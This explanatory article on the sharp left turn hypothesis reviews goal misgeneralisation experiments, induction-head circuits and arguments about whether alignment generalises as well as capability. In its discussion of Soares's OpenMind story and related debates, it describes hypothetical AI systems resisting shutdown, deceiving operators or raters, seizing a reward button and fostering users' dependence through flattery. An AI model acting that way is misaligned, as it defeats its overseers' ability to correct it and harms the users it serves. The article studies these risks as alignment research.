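# The sharp left turn, and whether controlling which circuits form in training could control how an AI generalises

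## What do alignment, generalisation and circuits mean in a trained network?

The sharp left turn is a predicted transition in which an AI system's capabilities extend to many new domains but its earlier alignment does not. The prediction is about how neural networks behave outside the conditions they were trained in. One proposed remedy is to influence the structures that form inside a network during training.

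### How training works

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. A language model often has billions of weights. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on a batch of examples are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. In its basic form, the loss depends only on the outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same loss, even if they compute those outputs in very different ways.

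Language models go through several rounds of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller set of examples, usually of the behaviour they want. Reinforcement learning uses a reward in place of example answers. The model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes the typical frontier system as the product of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

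Developers use some of the later training stages to shape the values a model will act on, and these same stages also make models more capable. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, capability gains increasingly come from this refinement after the initial training.

### Capability and alignment

Capability is what a system can do, including forming accurate beliefs and effective plans. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers intend. Capability is hard to measure because a model may not do something it is able to do. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally counts a model as capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to perform well there, for example with a better prompt or a few training examples, is quick compared with learning the task from scratch.

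Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs unlike those in its training. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations a model saw in training and the ones it meets later. Such a shift can break a model's capabilities or its alignment, and Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It can learn the order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, its capabilities failed, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead swapped the expert for a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered competently around the obstacles, followed the bot and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward. An agent that stood still or moved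 at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the alignment failure led to a lower score than the capability failure.

Better capabilities do not necessarily fix this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two learned parts: a model of how the world works and an estimate of how good each outcome is. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures. But if the estimate of what is good is systematically biased, the same improvement makes the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

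### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration of a competent failure uses CoinRun, a simple platform video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it from pixels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, which a program generated so that memorising a few routes would not be enough. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end, next to a wall.

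Then the researchers moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

The training reward could not have prevented this. On the training levels, an agent reaches the coin exactly when it reaches the right-hand end, so a reward for one is equivalent to a reward for the other. An agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end can therefore take the same actions and earn the same reward, which gives gradient descent no signal to separate them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin example to distinguish this problem, where the reward is correct, from goal misspecification, where developers reward the wrong thing.

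Training data are compatible with several internal solutions that behave differently on other data, which is called underdetermination. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that can both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals can produce an agent that pursues the wrong one outside that environment.

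Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only ever moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The researchers think it plausible that the 3.63-point difference came from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the agent jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

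Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would bump into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that baseline implies, so the coin may have attracted them slightly after all.

Armstrong and colleagues were also presenting a proprietary algorithm as a fix, which is a reason for some caution about their comparison. Still, the way the algorithm works shows how little information was missing from the training levels. It compared images from 50 new levels, without rewards, against the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person could then pick the correct one from two pictures. With that single bit of feedback and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

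"Go to the wall" describes what the original agent learned in the training levels as well as "go right" does. Langosco and colleagues tested the two descriptions by making the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it carried on through. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts, gave its highest values just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the same reward.

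### Inductive bias and goal misgeneralisation

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the training process may tend to find some rather than others, a tendency called inductive bias. Chance, such as the random starting values of the weights, can also affect which solution it finds. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitute goals that rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or that are achieved more often along the way.

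Predicting the bias in a given case is harder. In one of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young, however, found that shape generally drove agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a fixed colour and shape, then tested each one on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Both groups used convolutional networks, the usual design for images, so the bias evidently depends on more than the broad type of network. The particular objects and training set-up are likely causes.

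The order of training matters as well. When Brown and Young trained an agent on one goal and then on another, features of the earlier goal still had some influence on its choices, even when the later goal did not include them. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. A single score per object correctly predicted, for about 90% of the pairs set aside for testing, which of the two objects an agent would choose more often.

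Goal misgeneralisation is the name for what happened in CoinRun: a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The word "goal" need not imply a desire, or even a stored representation of an aim. Shah and colleagues mean only that the behaviour looks like a good solution to some task. Langosco and colleagues tried to make this exact. For a path τ through an environment, they compare two probabilities:

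- *p*_agt(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | R) η(R), the probability of the path if an agent is pursuing some reward R
- *p*_dev(τ) = Σ_d *p*(τ | d) η(d), the probability of the path if a "device" d, a fixed rule with no aim, is producing it

Here η is the weight given in advance to each possible reward or device. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new setting is low while *p*_agt is on average larger than *p*_dev. The researchers tried the measure on scripted paths in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.067 for a mostly random path, which stood for a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify how low a reward must be to count as "low".

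More varied training data can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. This works if developers know which feature to vary, as the researchers did here because they had built the ambiguity themselves.

Misgeneralisation can also occur when the training data is not perfectly ambiguous about the goal. In a small grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. It can also pick up shields, which destroy a monster on contact but earn no points. One agent trained only on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Its training data showed that apples earn points and shields do not, but an agent that overvalued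 shields did well enough in short episodes that training did not correct the error. Training on episodes of 100 steps removed the problem.

The agent in that game had destroyed the monsters itself, so its own success created the unfamiliar situation. The grid game is a very simple analogue of a self-generated distribution shift, one caused by the system's own discoveries.

### Circuits

Scores on the training levels could not show which goal the CoinRun agent had learned. Another approach is to look at the computation inside the network. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes it as a subgraph made up of some of the network's features and the weights that link them.

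The best-known example in language models is the induction head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic identified it in small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Given a sequence "A B ... A", an induction head predicts "B". If "Maria Kowalski" appears in a text and "Maria" appears again later, the induction head raises the probability that "Kowalski" comes next (treating each name as one token).

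Language models of this type, called transformers, process text in layers. They keep a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. Each head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for that position and every earlier one, then takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

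The circuit needs two such heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information to each position about the token before it, so the position of "Kowalski" now carries the information "preceded by Maria". In the later layer, at the second "Maria", the induction head's query matches positions that carry this information. The head therefore attends to "Kowalski", copies it, and increases its score as the next token. Without the previous-token head, the induction head could not locate "Kowalski", because a position's own token doesn't indicate what came before it.

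Researchers have checked this account in several ways:

- **Random text.** Elhage and colleagues fed the model a random string of tokens, repeated three times. Knowledge of which words usually go together is useless on such input, and the heads still attended to the right places.
- **The weights.** In the same small model, they multiplied out the relevant weight matrices and found the pattern that matching and copying require.
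- **Changing the design.** An ordinary model with one layer has no earlier head to supply the record, and it never forms induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, altered the keys so that each could mix in information from the previous token. With that change, one-layer models made the large gain in using earlier context that they otherwise lack.
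- **Removal.** Researchers switch a head off while the model runs, which they call ablation, and measure what the model loses.

Removing a component gives the most direct evidence that it matters. Olsson and colleagues found that small models built only from attention layers lost almost all the improvement in prediction that comes from earlier context when their induction heads were removed. They had no removal tests for their largest models, where the evidence was mainly a correlation, with the heads forming abruptly at the same time as the ability to use earlier context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences when all their induction heads were switched off. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little or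 no harm. A model with 3 billion parameters dropped severely but stayed above chance without its induction heads, so something else in it could perform part of the task.

Induction heads also show concretely how a circuit affects generalisation. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied work largely as tables of which tokens tend to follow which others. Such a table and an induction head both lower the loss on ordinary text, but only the induction head helps on a repeated string of random tokens, because its rule holds whatever A and B are. The rule can also extend beyond literal copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passes the random-token test and also matches words across languages. When the model processes the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in the earlier version that corresponds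 to the one coming next.

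## What does the sharp left turn claim?

When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. The sharp left turn is a prediction that a far more capable system will fail in a similar way, and that its own growing abilities will create the unfamiliar conditions in which it fails. Nate Soares introduced the name in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of highly capable AI.

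Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI that generalises well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would probably not need explicit training for its most skilled feats, and it could threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. In a follow-up post, Soares predicts that alignment will not generalise as well as capabilities at this point, and that the transition will probably break alignment properties the system already had.

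He does not think the problem is unsolvable. He calls it "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", and says he is pessimistic because he sees almost nobody working on its hardest parts. A solution would have to keep the system aligned through the transition or align it afterwards.

### The origin in "AGI Ruin"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, had already stated the central idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. He wrote, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

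Several other items on his list lead up to this. Developers can't teach a system to be safe by letting it do lethal things and marking those as mistakes. They have to train it in conditions where it can't do great harm, then rely on its alignment carrying over to dangerous ones. Training conditions also differ from real use because a million failed attempts at an enormous real-world task would be too expensive.

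Yudkowsky also regards a rise in intelligence as a drastic distribution shift in itself, because a more capable system has new options in the world and new ways of thinking. Some problems may appear only after that shift. For example, a system might try to look more aligned than it is to deceive its programmers. A weak system can't do this, so its developers can't observe the problem early and correct it. If capabilities rise quickly, he expects many such problems to appear at about the same time.

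These points explain why alignment has to generalise across a large gap, and why developers might get only one attempt at it. They don't show that alignment will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument that it will fail is that many kinds of training push a system towards the same methods of accurate thinking, while nothing comparable pushes it towards the intended goals.

### The story of OpenMind

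Soares illustrates the prediction with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and other simulated environments. The team finds that simple training is enough to make the systems pursue objectives described in English. It wants a system that people can switch off, so it trains the AI to let certain characters, who stand for its operators, remove it from a game. To limit side effects, it trains the AI not to strip-mine the landscape in the game Minecraft. The AI also learns to answer moral questions, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, as well as it answers other questions. From these results, OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy.

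Then the system's capabilities extend far beyond its training. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this lesson carries over to the new domains, but the lesson about shutdown does not. The system starts trying to avoid being switched off, and deceives people when that is useful. Soares's explanation is that an accurate view of bad situations helps with almost any goal, whereas being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal.

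The ending is Soares's prediction, and the story provides no evidence for it. But the story does illustrate how a team could go wrong with accurate test results. The system did accept shutdown in the games, but OpenMind wrongly assumed that it would also do so in the real world once it could foresee shutdown and prevent it.

Soares says two other problems follow from this one. Developers need to be able to direct a capable AI towards an objective they choose, and they need it to be corrigible, which means it has little unintended impact and lets people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky combined the two in a test where an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry so exactly requires great capability, making the strawberry and not something else shows that the developers can direct the AI, and stopping afterwards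 shows that it is corrigible.

One reader objected in a comment on the post that the strawberry task may be harder than alignment needs to be, because an AI that cared about people might refuse to stand by while people were dying. The objection affects how well the task represents the problem, but not the prediction about OpenMind's training.

### Recursive self-improvement is not required

Soares uses "sharp left turn" to describe an AI gaining intelligence general enough to be dangerous, of the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He says that recursive self-improvement, a common picture of runaway AI in which a system redesigns itself and each improved version makes further improvements, is only one way this could happen. He notes that humans greatly outperform other animals even though they do not understand or control their own minds well enough to redesign them.

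So showing that AI systems cannot rewrite their own weights or code would not refute him. But some of the proposed routes to the transition involve self-improvement in a looser sense. For example, a system that writes itself better instructions becomes more capable without changing its weights.

### Three claims and two optional ones

Soares's account leaves several assumptions bundled together. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, separated them. The four researchers worked on alignment at the AI company DeepMind, and they divided the threat into three main claims:

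1. Capabilities will generalise far. The system will perform well in many new domains that its training did not optimise for, with no tuning for each one.
2. Alignment techniques that worked previously will fail during this transition.
3. Humans will be unable to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens.

The first claim matters because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity, so a system could only gain that ability from skills it learned for other purposes.

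Krakovna and colleagues' second claim is that developers will need qualitatively different alignment techniques, not just adjustments to existing ones, because the new capability comes from something new or reaches a qualitatively higher level. Capability could reach that higher level even if developers only scale up the same training methods.

The third claim could come true in two ways. People might not notice the transition, because it is too fast or they aren't paying attention. Or they might notice it but fail to make enough progress on alignment in time. Krakovna and colleagues connect this to Yudkowsky's argument that developers cannot simply decide not to build AGI. He expects that within two years of one developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, so restraint by the leader only delays the danger.

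They add two optional claims, either of which would make the situation worse. Capabilities in different domains might all generalise at the same time, and they might do so in a discrete transition instead of continuously.

These raise the risk. If a system became good at persuading people several years before it became good at bioengineering, its developers could study how it used the first ability before it had the second. If both abilities arrive together, the developers don't get that warning. A discrete transition leaves less time to respond, which makes the third claim more likely to be true.

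### How capabilities could outpace training

Krakovna and colleagues also proposed mechanisms for the first claim. In all of them, the system does much of its learning or reasoning outside gradient descent. They compare this to human culture, which changes much faster than human genes.

Induction heads already do a modest version of such learning. They use a pattern from the text in the model's context immediately, without any change to the model's weights. The proposed mechanisms would extend this ability much further.

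The first group comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A model might search through possible plans internally, or contain competing processes that undergo a kind of natural selection. It could also reason about how to think better, or set up subordinate agents to do parts of its work. In each case, the model can find solutions that its training never specifically rewarded.

A model could also improve by keeping notes. Krakovna and colleagues imagine one that writes documents to itself or searches for prompts that make it perform better. A useful note can change the model's behaviour as soon as the model reads it, whereas gradient descent needs many small steps. Later notes can build on earlier ones, and keeping notes might at some point become the main way the system learns.

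Gradient descent might also find a general method for learning by itself, which is known as meta-learning. Early in training, a model may rely on separate rules of thumb for each domain. A general learning algorithm could replace them and let the model learn new things much faster. This could happen without the developers intending it, as long as the algorithm performed better than the rules of thumb on the training tasks.

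The remaining mechanisms for the first claim increase how long a model can effectively think. If developers give a model a memory, its knowledge may grow past a critical point, after which alignment methods that had seemed to work may fail. This might happen even without a memory, because the model can receive information about its earlier work if people use its outputs in the world and some of the results come back as later inputs. An input might also explain a more efficient way to reason step by step. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a model that can do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's worth.

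These routes would matter for alignment because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both act through gradient descent. If a system gains most of its new ability without gradient descent, developers can no longer assume that each gain comes with further alignment training.

### How the change could be abrupt

Krakovna and colleagues propose that a capability overhang could cause a discrete transition, which is an optional part of the sharp left turn claim. In an overhang, a system improves steadily at many skills, but a weakness in one limits what it can do with the others. When something removes the weakness, performance rises in many domains at once. For example, a model might know a great deal of chemistry and programming but lose track of any task that takes more than an hour. If it got better at keeping track of tasks, all its knowledge would become more useful.

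Their main candidate for the missing piece is situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its place in the world and of how its training and deployment work. A system with this knowledge can take its real circumstances into account when it plans, and so use its existing skills more effectively. A better method of learning from low-quality data could have a similar effect.

They also compare the overhang to few-shot prompting, in which a user puts a few worked examples in a prompt and a model then performs a task it had seemed unable to do. The model had already gained the ability in training, and the prompt revealed it. If a dangerous capability appeared this way, no weight update would occur at that moment, so an alignment method based on such updates would have no point at which to act.

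All of these mechanisms are hypotheses. Krakovna and colleagues called their breakdown a work in progress and offered no experiments to support it. Some of the mechanisms also require bigger assumptions than others. A model needs only somewhere to write in order to store notes, but replacing most of its earlier methods with a general learning algorithm would be a major internal change.

### How alignment could be lost

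The mechanisms so far concern capability. A system that learns quickly from its own notes could use those notes to do what its developers want more effectively, so the second claim is true only if something else goes wrong.

One possibility is that the system keeps the goals it already had. Training may have given it goals that lead to the intended behaviour in every situation it has met, but once it has more options, it finds better ways to achieve those goals, ways its developers never wanted. The agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone is a small example, since it had overvalued shields from the beginning. This reading fits Soares's remark that the transition will reveal that the system's alignment was shallow.

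The other possibility is that new goals replace the old ones. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of Soares's post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this might happen during reinforcement learning. At first, a network may contain a loose collection of algorithms and rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. A more coherent agent would score better, so gradient descent moves the network towards one. This agent stores its goals in a different form, and the gradient doesn't require them to match the earlier goals. The change could be gradual, as the parts best at pursuing goals gain influence, or the network could switch from one solution to the other.

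This second account probably overstates how far the new goals can depart from the intended ones. If the developers are still training the system on examples of good behaviour, gradient descent will favour the coherent agent only if it does well on those examples. Its goals can differ from the intended ones only in ways that do not worsen its performance on the examples. The same underdetermination allowed the CoinRun agent to ignore the coin. The reviewer also admits that they have not worked on the problem and do not understand it well.

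If the system already has the wrong goals, developers could in principle discover them before its capabilities extend, but they could not discover goals that form only during the transition. A model that preserved its own goals would avoid this second kind of failure, but its goals could still have been wrong from the start.

### Which claims are necessary

Krakovna later reviewed the breakdown, which she still endorsed, and described the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat model. That model, which she included in the collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), came from a group of DeepMind researchers who had asked what the most likely cause would be if misaligned AI did bring about an existential catastrophe. They settled on a system that seeks power in pursuit of goals its designers did not intend, as a result of faulty rewards, goal misgeneralisation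 or both. The two models share some of their claims:

| Claim | Sharp left turn | Broader threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalise far | Required | Included |
| Different domains generalise together | Optional | Not included |
| The change is a discrete transition | Optional | Not included |
| Earlier alignment techniques fail | Required | Probably in a weaker form |
| Humans cannot intervene | Required | Included |

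The weaker form requires only that alignment techniques fail in some way on more powerful systems. For example, developers' tools for inspecting a model's reasoning might not detect its deception. Krakovna expects most such failures to have causes other than the techniques being fundamentally inadequate for more powerful systems. The strong form of the second claim is therefore the distinctive part of the sharp left turn, and someone can reject it and still think that advanced AI is very dangerous.

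Whether the turn has to be sudden is less settled. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry defines it as capabilities generalising across many domains while earlier alignment properties fail to, with no requirement about speed. But Soares writes of capabilities that leap forward and improve quickly, and the word "sharp" also suggests suddenness.

A reader asked him whether his overall pessimism depended on this. If capabilities grow a little at a time, the reader suggested, developers can correct each small alignment failure as it appears, so that alignment keeps up with capabilities. But the reader added that above some level of capability, people may be unable to tell whether a system's outputs are aligned, and so be unable to correct it reliably. One careless developer could also increase capabilities much faster than the rest. Gradual progress would weaken the third claim considerably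 without disproving the second.

### Is the claim falsifiable?

Soares himself raised the objection that if good behaviour before the transition doesn't count as evidence against his prediction, perhaps nothing does.

He replies that he is listing in advance the results he would not count as evidence against his view, partly so that he can point to the list when people ask him to change his mind. One such result is a language model learning to answer moral questions as well as it answers others. He expects AI systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the transition, and thinks this will create a false sense of security. He also concedes that people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects is already available.

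A better technical understanding of intelligence could persuade him that he is wrong. So could AI systems passing certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, although he doesn't specify the thresholds and only hopes that he would recognise them. A full superintelligence that arrived without a sharp left turn would convince him, but too late to be of any use.

This answers the charge in its strict form, since he describes outcomes that would prove him wrong. His treatment of good test results is also reasonable up to a point. If he and his critics both expect an AI to do well on moral questions before any transition, a good score doesn't favour either view. But then good scores can't support his prediction either, so it has to rest on theoretical argument and the analogy with human evolution.

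The unspecified thresholds are a more serious weakness. In a discussion of the essay *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, one participant argued that capabilities will probably grow fairly smoothly, which would let developers learn from each generation of models and fix what was missing. Another paraphrased this, admittedly uncharitably, as the claim that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet.

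If AI improves without a sharp left turn, how much that counts against the claim depends on when its proponents expected the turn. Suppose someone gives a sharp left turn a 50% chance and thinks it would be equally likely to come at any of five successive levels of capability. If AI passes the first two levels without one, the probability should fall to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5), or 37.5%. Someone who also started at 50% but expected the turn only at the fifth level should stay at 50%. Soares gave no such distribution, so we can't calculate how far his confidence should fall as systems improve without a turn.

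The breakdown by Krakovna and colleagues is more useful here because researchers can study its parts separately. They can measure whether abilities in different domains improve together, and whether behaviour instilled at one level of capability persists at a higher one. Another of Soares's readers suggested studying abrupt changes that already occur in training, such as the formation of induction heads or "grokking", where a network that has only memorised its training data suddenly begins to generalise. If trained behaviour often failed to survive such changes, that would be some evidence for the second claim. If it did survive, Soares could reasonably reply that these changes are far smaller than the one he has in mind.

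## Why might capabilities generalise further than alignment?

The same training gives an AI both its skills and its good behaviour. Anyone who predicts a sharp left turn therefore has to explain why the skills would carry over to new domains but the good behaviour would not. Yudkowsky and Soares offered an explanation in 2022, and later writers have extended or disputed it.

The claim is about what training produces. If developers train an AI on varied, difficult tasks and reward the behaviour they like, they should expect general competence, because little else does well on such tasks. They should be less confident of getting general honesty, because other motives could have earned the same reward. If training did produce true honesty or kindness, it would still work in unfamiliar places. A truly honest system would be as honest about bioengineering as about Minecraft.

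### Feedback from reality

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training corrects beliefs in a way that it doesn't correct goals. A false belief, or a faulty method of forming beliefs, leads to wrong predictions, so reality "hits back", as Yudkowsky puts it, and training corrects the error. But nothing corrects an unintended goal that leads to the intended behaviour on every training example, as in CoinRun.

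Yudkowsky adds that the question of what the world is like has roughly one right answer, whereas a system could consistently pursue any of a vast number of goals. Pressure to think more consistently would therefore not lead it to the intended goal.

Readers of *Will Capabilities Generalise More*, a post that lists arguments for the asymmetry, debated this point. One objected that training corrects bad behaviour too, because developers also train models on records of which outputs people prefer, so bad behaviour raises the loss just as a bad prediction does. Another replied that training corrects only what raises the loss, and the loss doesn't capture what people really want. An AI can raise its ratings by deceiving the raters, and it could get the maximum reward by killing everyone and taking over the reward button.

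Goals do get feedback, but it comes from people's judgements, which an AI can influence. Its skill at designing a bridge is tested by whether the bridge stands up, and persuading someone that it will doesn't change the result.

Developers might start with a crude signal, such as human approval, and plan to improve it when it stops working. A further comment argued that their way of noticing this would also be imperfect, because people often can't tell where a problem occurred even in hindsight. Capability research suffers much less from this, since almost any feedback on a reasonably difficult task selects for capability.

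A participant called TurnTrout strongly disagreed that feedback has to be safe to maximise, because feedback changes the network without necessarily making it seek more feedback. Suppose an AI says that it hates dogs and then denies saying it. If a developer penalises the lie, training weakens the computation that produced it. The AI might learn to be honest where a human would lie, or it might learn something quite alien. On this view, the penalty should be judged by whether it helps good motives develop.

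This is a fair correction to the idea that an imperfect reward must produce an AI that seeks out the imperfections. But developers are still unsure which lesson the AI learned. TurnTrout later agreed that people can't solve alignment just by watching whether an AI behaves well and adjusting its training, unless they have a theory for interpreting what they see.

Another participant was more optimistic about human judgement. They argued that people are mainly inconsistent in borderline cases, and would reliably say that they don't want to be killed, as long as they understand what a plan involves. AI systems could help them understand, for example by debating each other in front of a human judge. The reply was that exposing a deception would have to be easier than creating one in nearly every case, because a hostile system would look for the exceptions.

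### Competence as an attractor

Soares describes good capabilities as something like an "attractor well", a hollow that a ball rolls into from many starting points. Many kinds of training share the same lessons about accurate thinking, and those lessons have a simple logical structure behind them, much as arithmetic lies behind every fact about adding and dividing bags of apples.

The well has a free parameter, which is what the system is trying to achieve. A standard formula for rational choice makes this clear. An ideal planner picks the action

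*a** = argmax_*a* Σ_*o* *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*)

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the planner takes action *a*, and *U*(*o*) is how much the planner values that outcome. Almost any evidence improves *P*, and practice at almost any task improves the search for the best *a*, but neither changes *U*. A trained network may not contain *P*, *U* and the search as separate parts.

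Soares also thinks that growing competence will damage the alignment a system already has. For example, if OpenMind's system accepted shutdown only as a habit, the habit would interfere with its plans once it could plan well. He expects better planning to eliminate such habits, as the development of arithmetic eliminated earlier mistakes in arithmetic.

That second step also assumes that training has already instilled the wrong goal or a shallow habit. If the system really wanted people to be able to switch it off, planning better would make it better at helping them do so. The attractor argument shows only that competence doesn't determine the goal. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that instilling the right goal is impossible, and says that human science and engineering could overcome every difficulty on his list given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

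### What lowers the loss

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (19 August 2026) gives a reason to think that training will often instil the wrong goal. Lucius Bushnaq, who works on the internal structure of neural networks, wrote it at the AI company Goodfire. He agrees that a model which acts smart in training usually stays smart elsewhere. But he rejects the conclusion he thinks many people draw from this, that a model which acts aligned in training should also stay aligned.

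His argument starts from the messiness of training. Labels contain mistakes, programs contain bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered. General capability is useful despite these problems. If developers meant to train a model to memorise weather data but accidentally gave it the Spanish Wikipedia, it might recite weather data less well than they hoped, but it would know more than before. If a video game was awkward to control, a model might learn it slowly but still get better at staying coherent over a long task. Even a model that cheats can become more capable, because deceiving a good supervisor takes skill.

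Alignment is a much narrower target than capability. Bushnaq imagines a model with something like human empathy that has to solve ten million calculus problems in a row. It might spend some of its reasoning on whether this is a good use of its time or what its overseers think of it. A model with a stranger goal that let it concentrate completely would score slightly better. Human ratings can cause a similar problem if they reward agreeableness more than sincerity.

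In CoinRun, both goals earned the same reward, so the reward didn't determine which one the model learned. Bushnaq argues that in realistic training, a model with the intended values will often score worse than one without them, because it won't take every opportunity to lower its loss. Neural networks' tendency to find simple solutions doesn't help, because the simplest program that fits the data will contain a good description of the world but probably won't have the goals that the people who wrote the data intended.

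It's hard to say how often this happens, because the argument relies on imagined cases. An AI that wanted to help its developers would have a good reason to concentrate on the calculus. Gradient descent also doesn't always find the lowest loss, so a tiny disadvantage might not matter. The example of agreeableness is more convincing, because the raters prefer the wrong behaviour, and a sincere model loses reward whenever it tells them something unwelcome.

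### Errors of skill and errors of value

Bushnaq's other main argument is about flaws that survive training. He imagines a model trained partly on logarithm problems whose answers happened to begin with 2 almost every time. The model learned a sound general method for calculating logarithms, but also a habit of making the first digit a 2. For the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.699, it might give 2.699.

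The model can correct the habit during later work, even though training failed to. Raising 10 to the power of 2.699 gives about 500, so the answer contradicts other arithmetic that the model can do. If the model uses the number to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation will work badly. The model can then look for the fault, trace it to the logarithm and recalculate it, ignoring its first instinct. It might even notice the error partway through its reasoning. The error gives the model feedback by getting in the way of its goal, so no trainer is needed.

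The matching case is a model that developers train to be nice, with raters who also give slightly higher scores to flattery. The model comes to value both doing things that seem nice and making people psychologically dependent on it when it can. Suppose a lonely user starts to consult it about every decision. No calculation fails, and the conversations are going well by the model's own standards. The model might notice its desire to make people dependent, but it can judge that desire only by its current values, which include the desire itself. It might reject the flattery, reject the niceness, or merge the two into a new trait. The user's family might object, but this corrects the model only if it already cares about such objections.

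Bushnaq sees the same contrast in people. They try to calm a rush of adrenaline during a maths test, but they don't give up contraception just because it defeats the evolutionary function of sex.

A model can't always correct flaws in its own skills. Bushnaq accepts that some flaws may be so large that the model can't think clearly enough to find them. Feedback can also be slow, as with a forecast about the next 50 years. And recalculating one logarithm doesn't change the model's weights, so it could make the same mistake in the next conversation unless it keeps a note or developers train it on the result.

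The model in the dependence example might encourage dependence because it believes that dependent users are happier. That would be a factual mistake, and evidence about those users could correct it. The evidence would make no difference if the model valued dependence for its own sake. Some apparent errors of value will be factual mistakes of this kind, but developers may be unable to tell which ones from the model's behaviour.

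### Millidge's case for the reverse

Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), after reading a paper on training language models from human feedback. This method often uses a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output, to train a policy, which produces the outputs. The paper conjectured that the reward model usually generalises better than the policy. If judging outcomes is easier to learn than bringing them about, an AI's judgement of what is good might generalise further than its ability to act.

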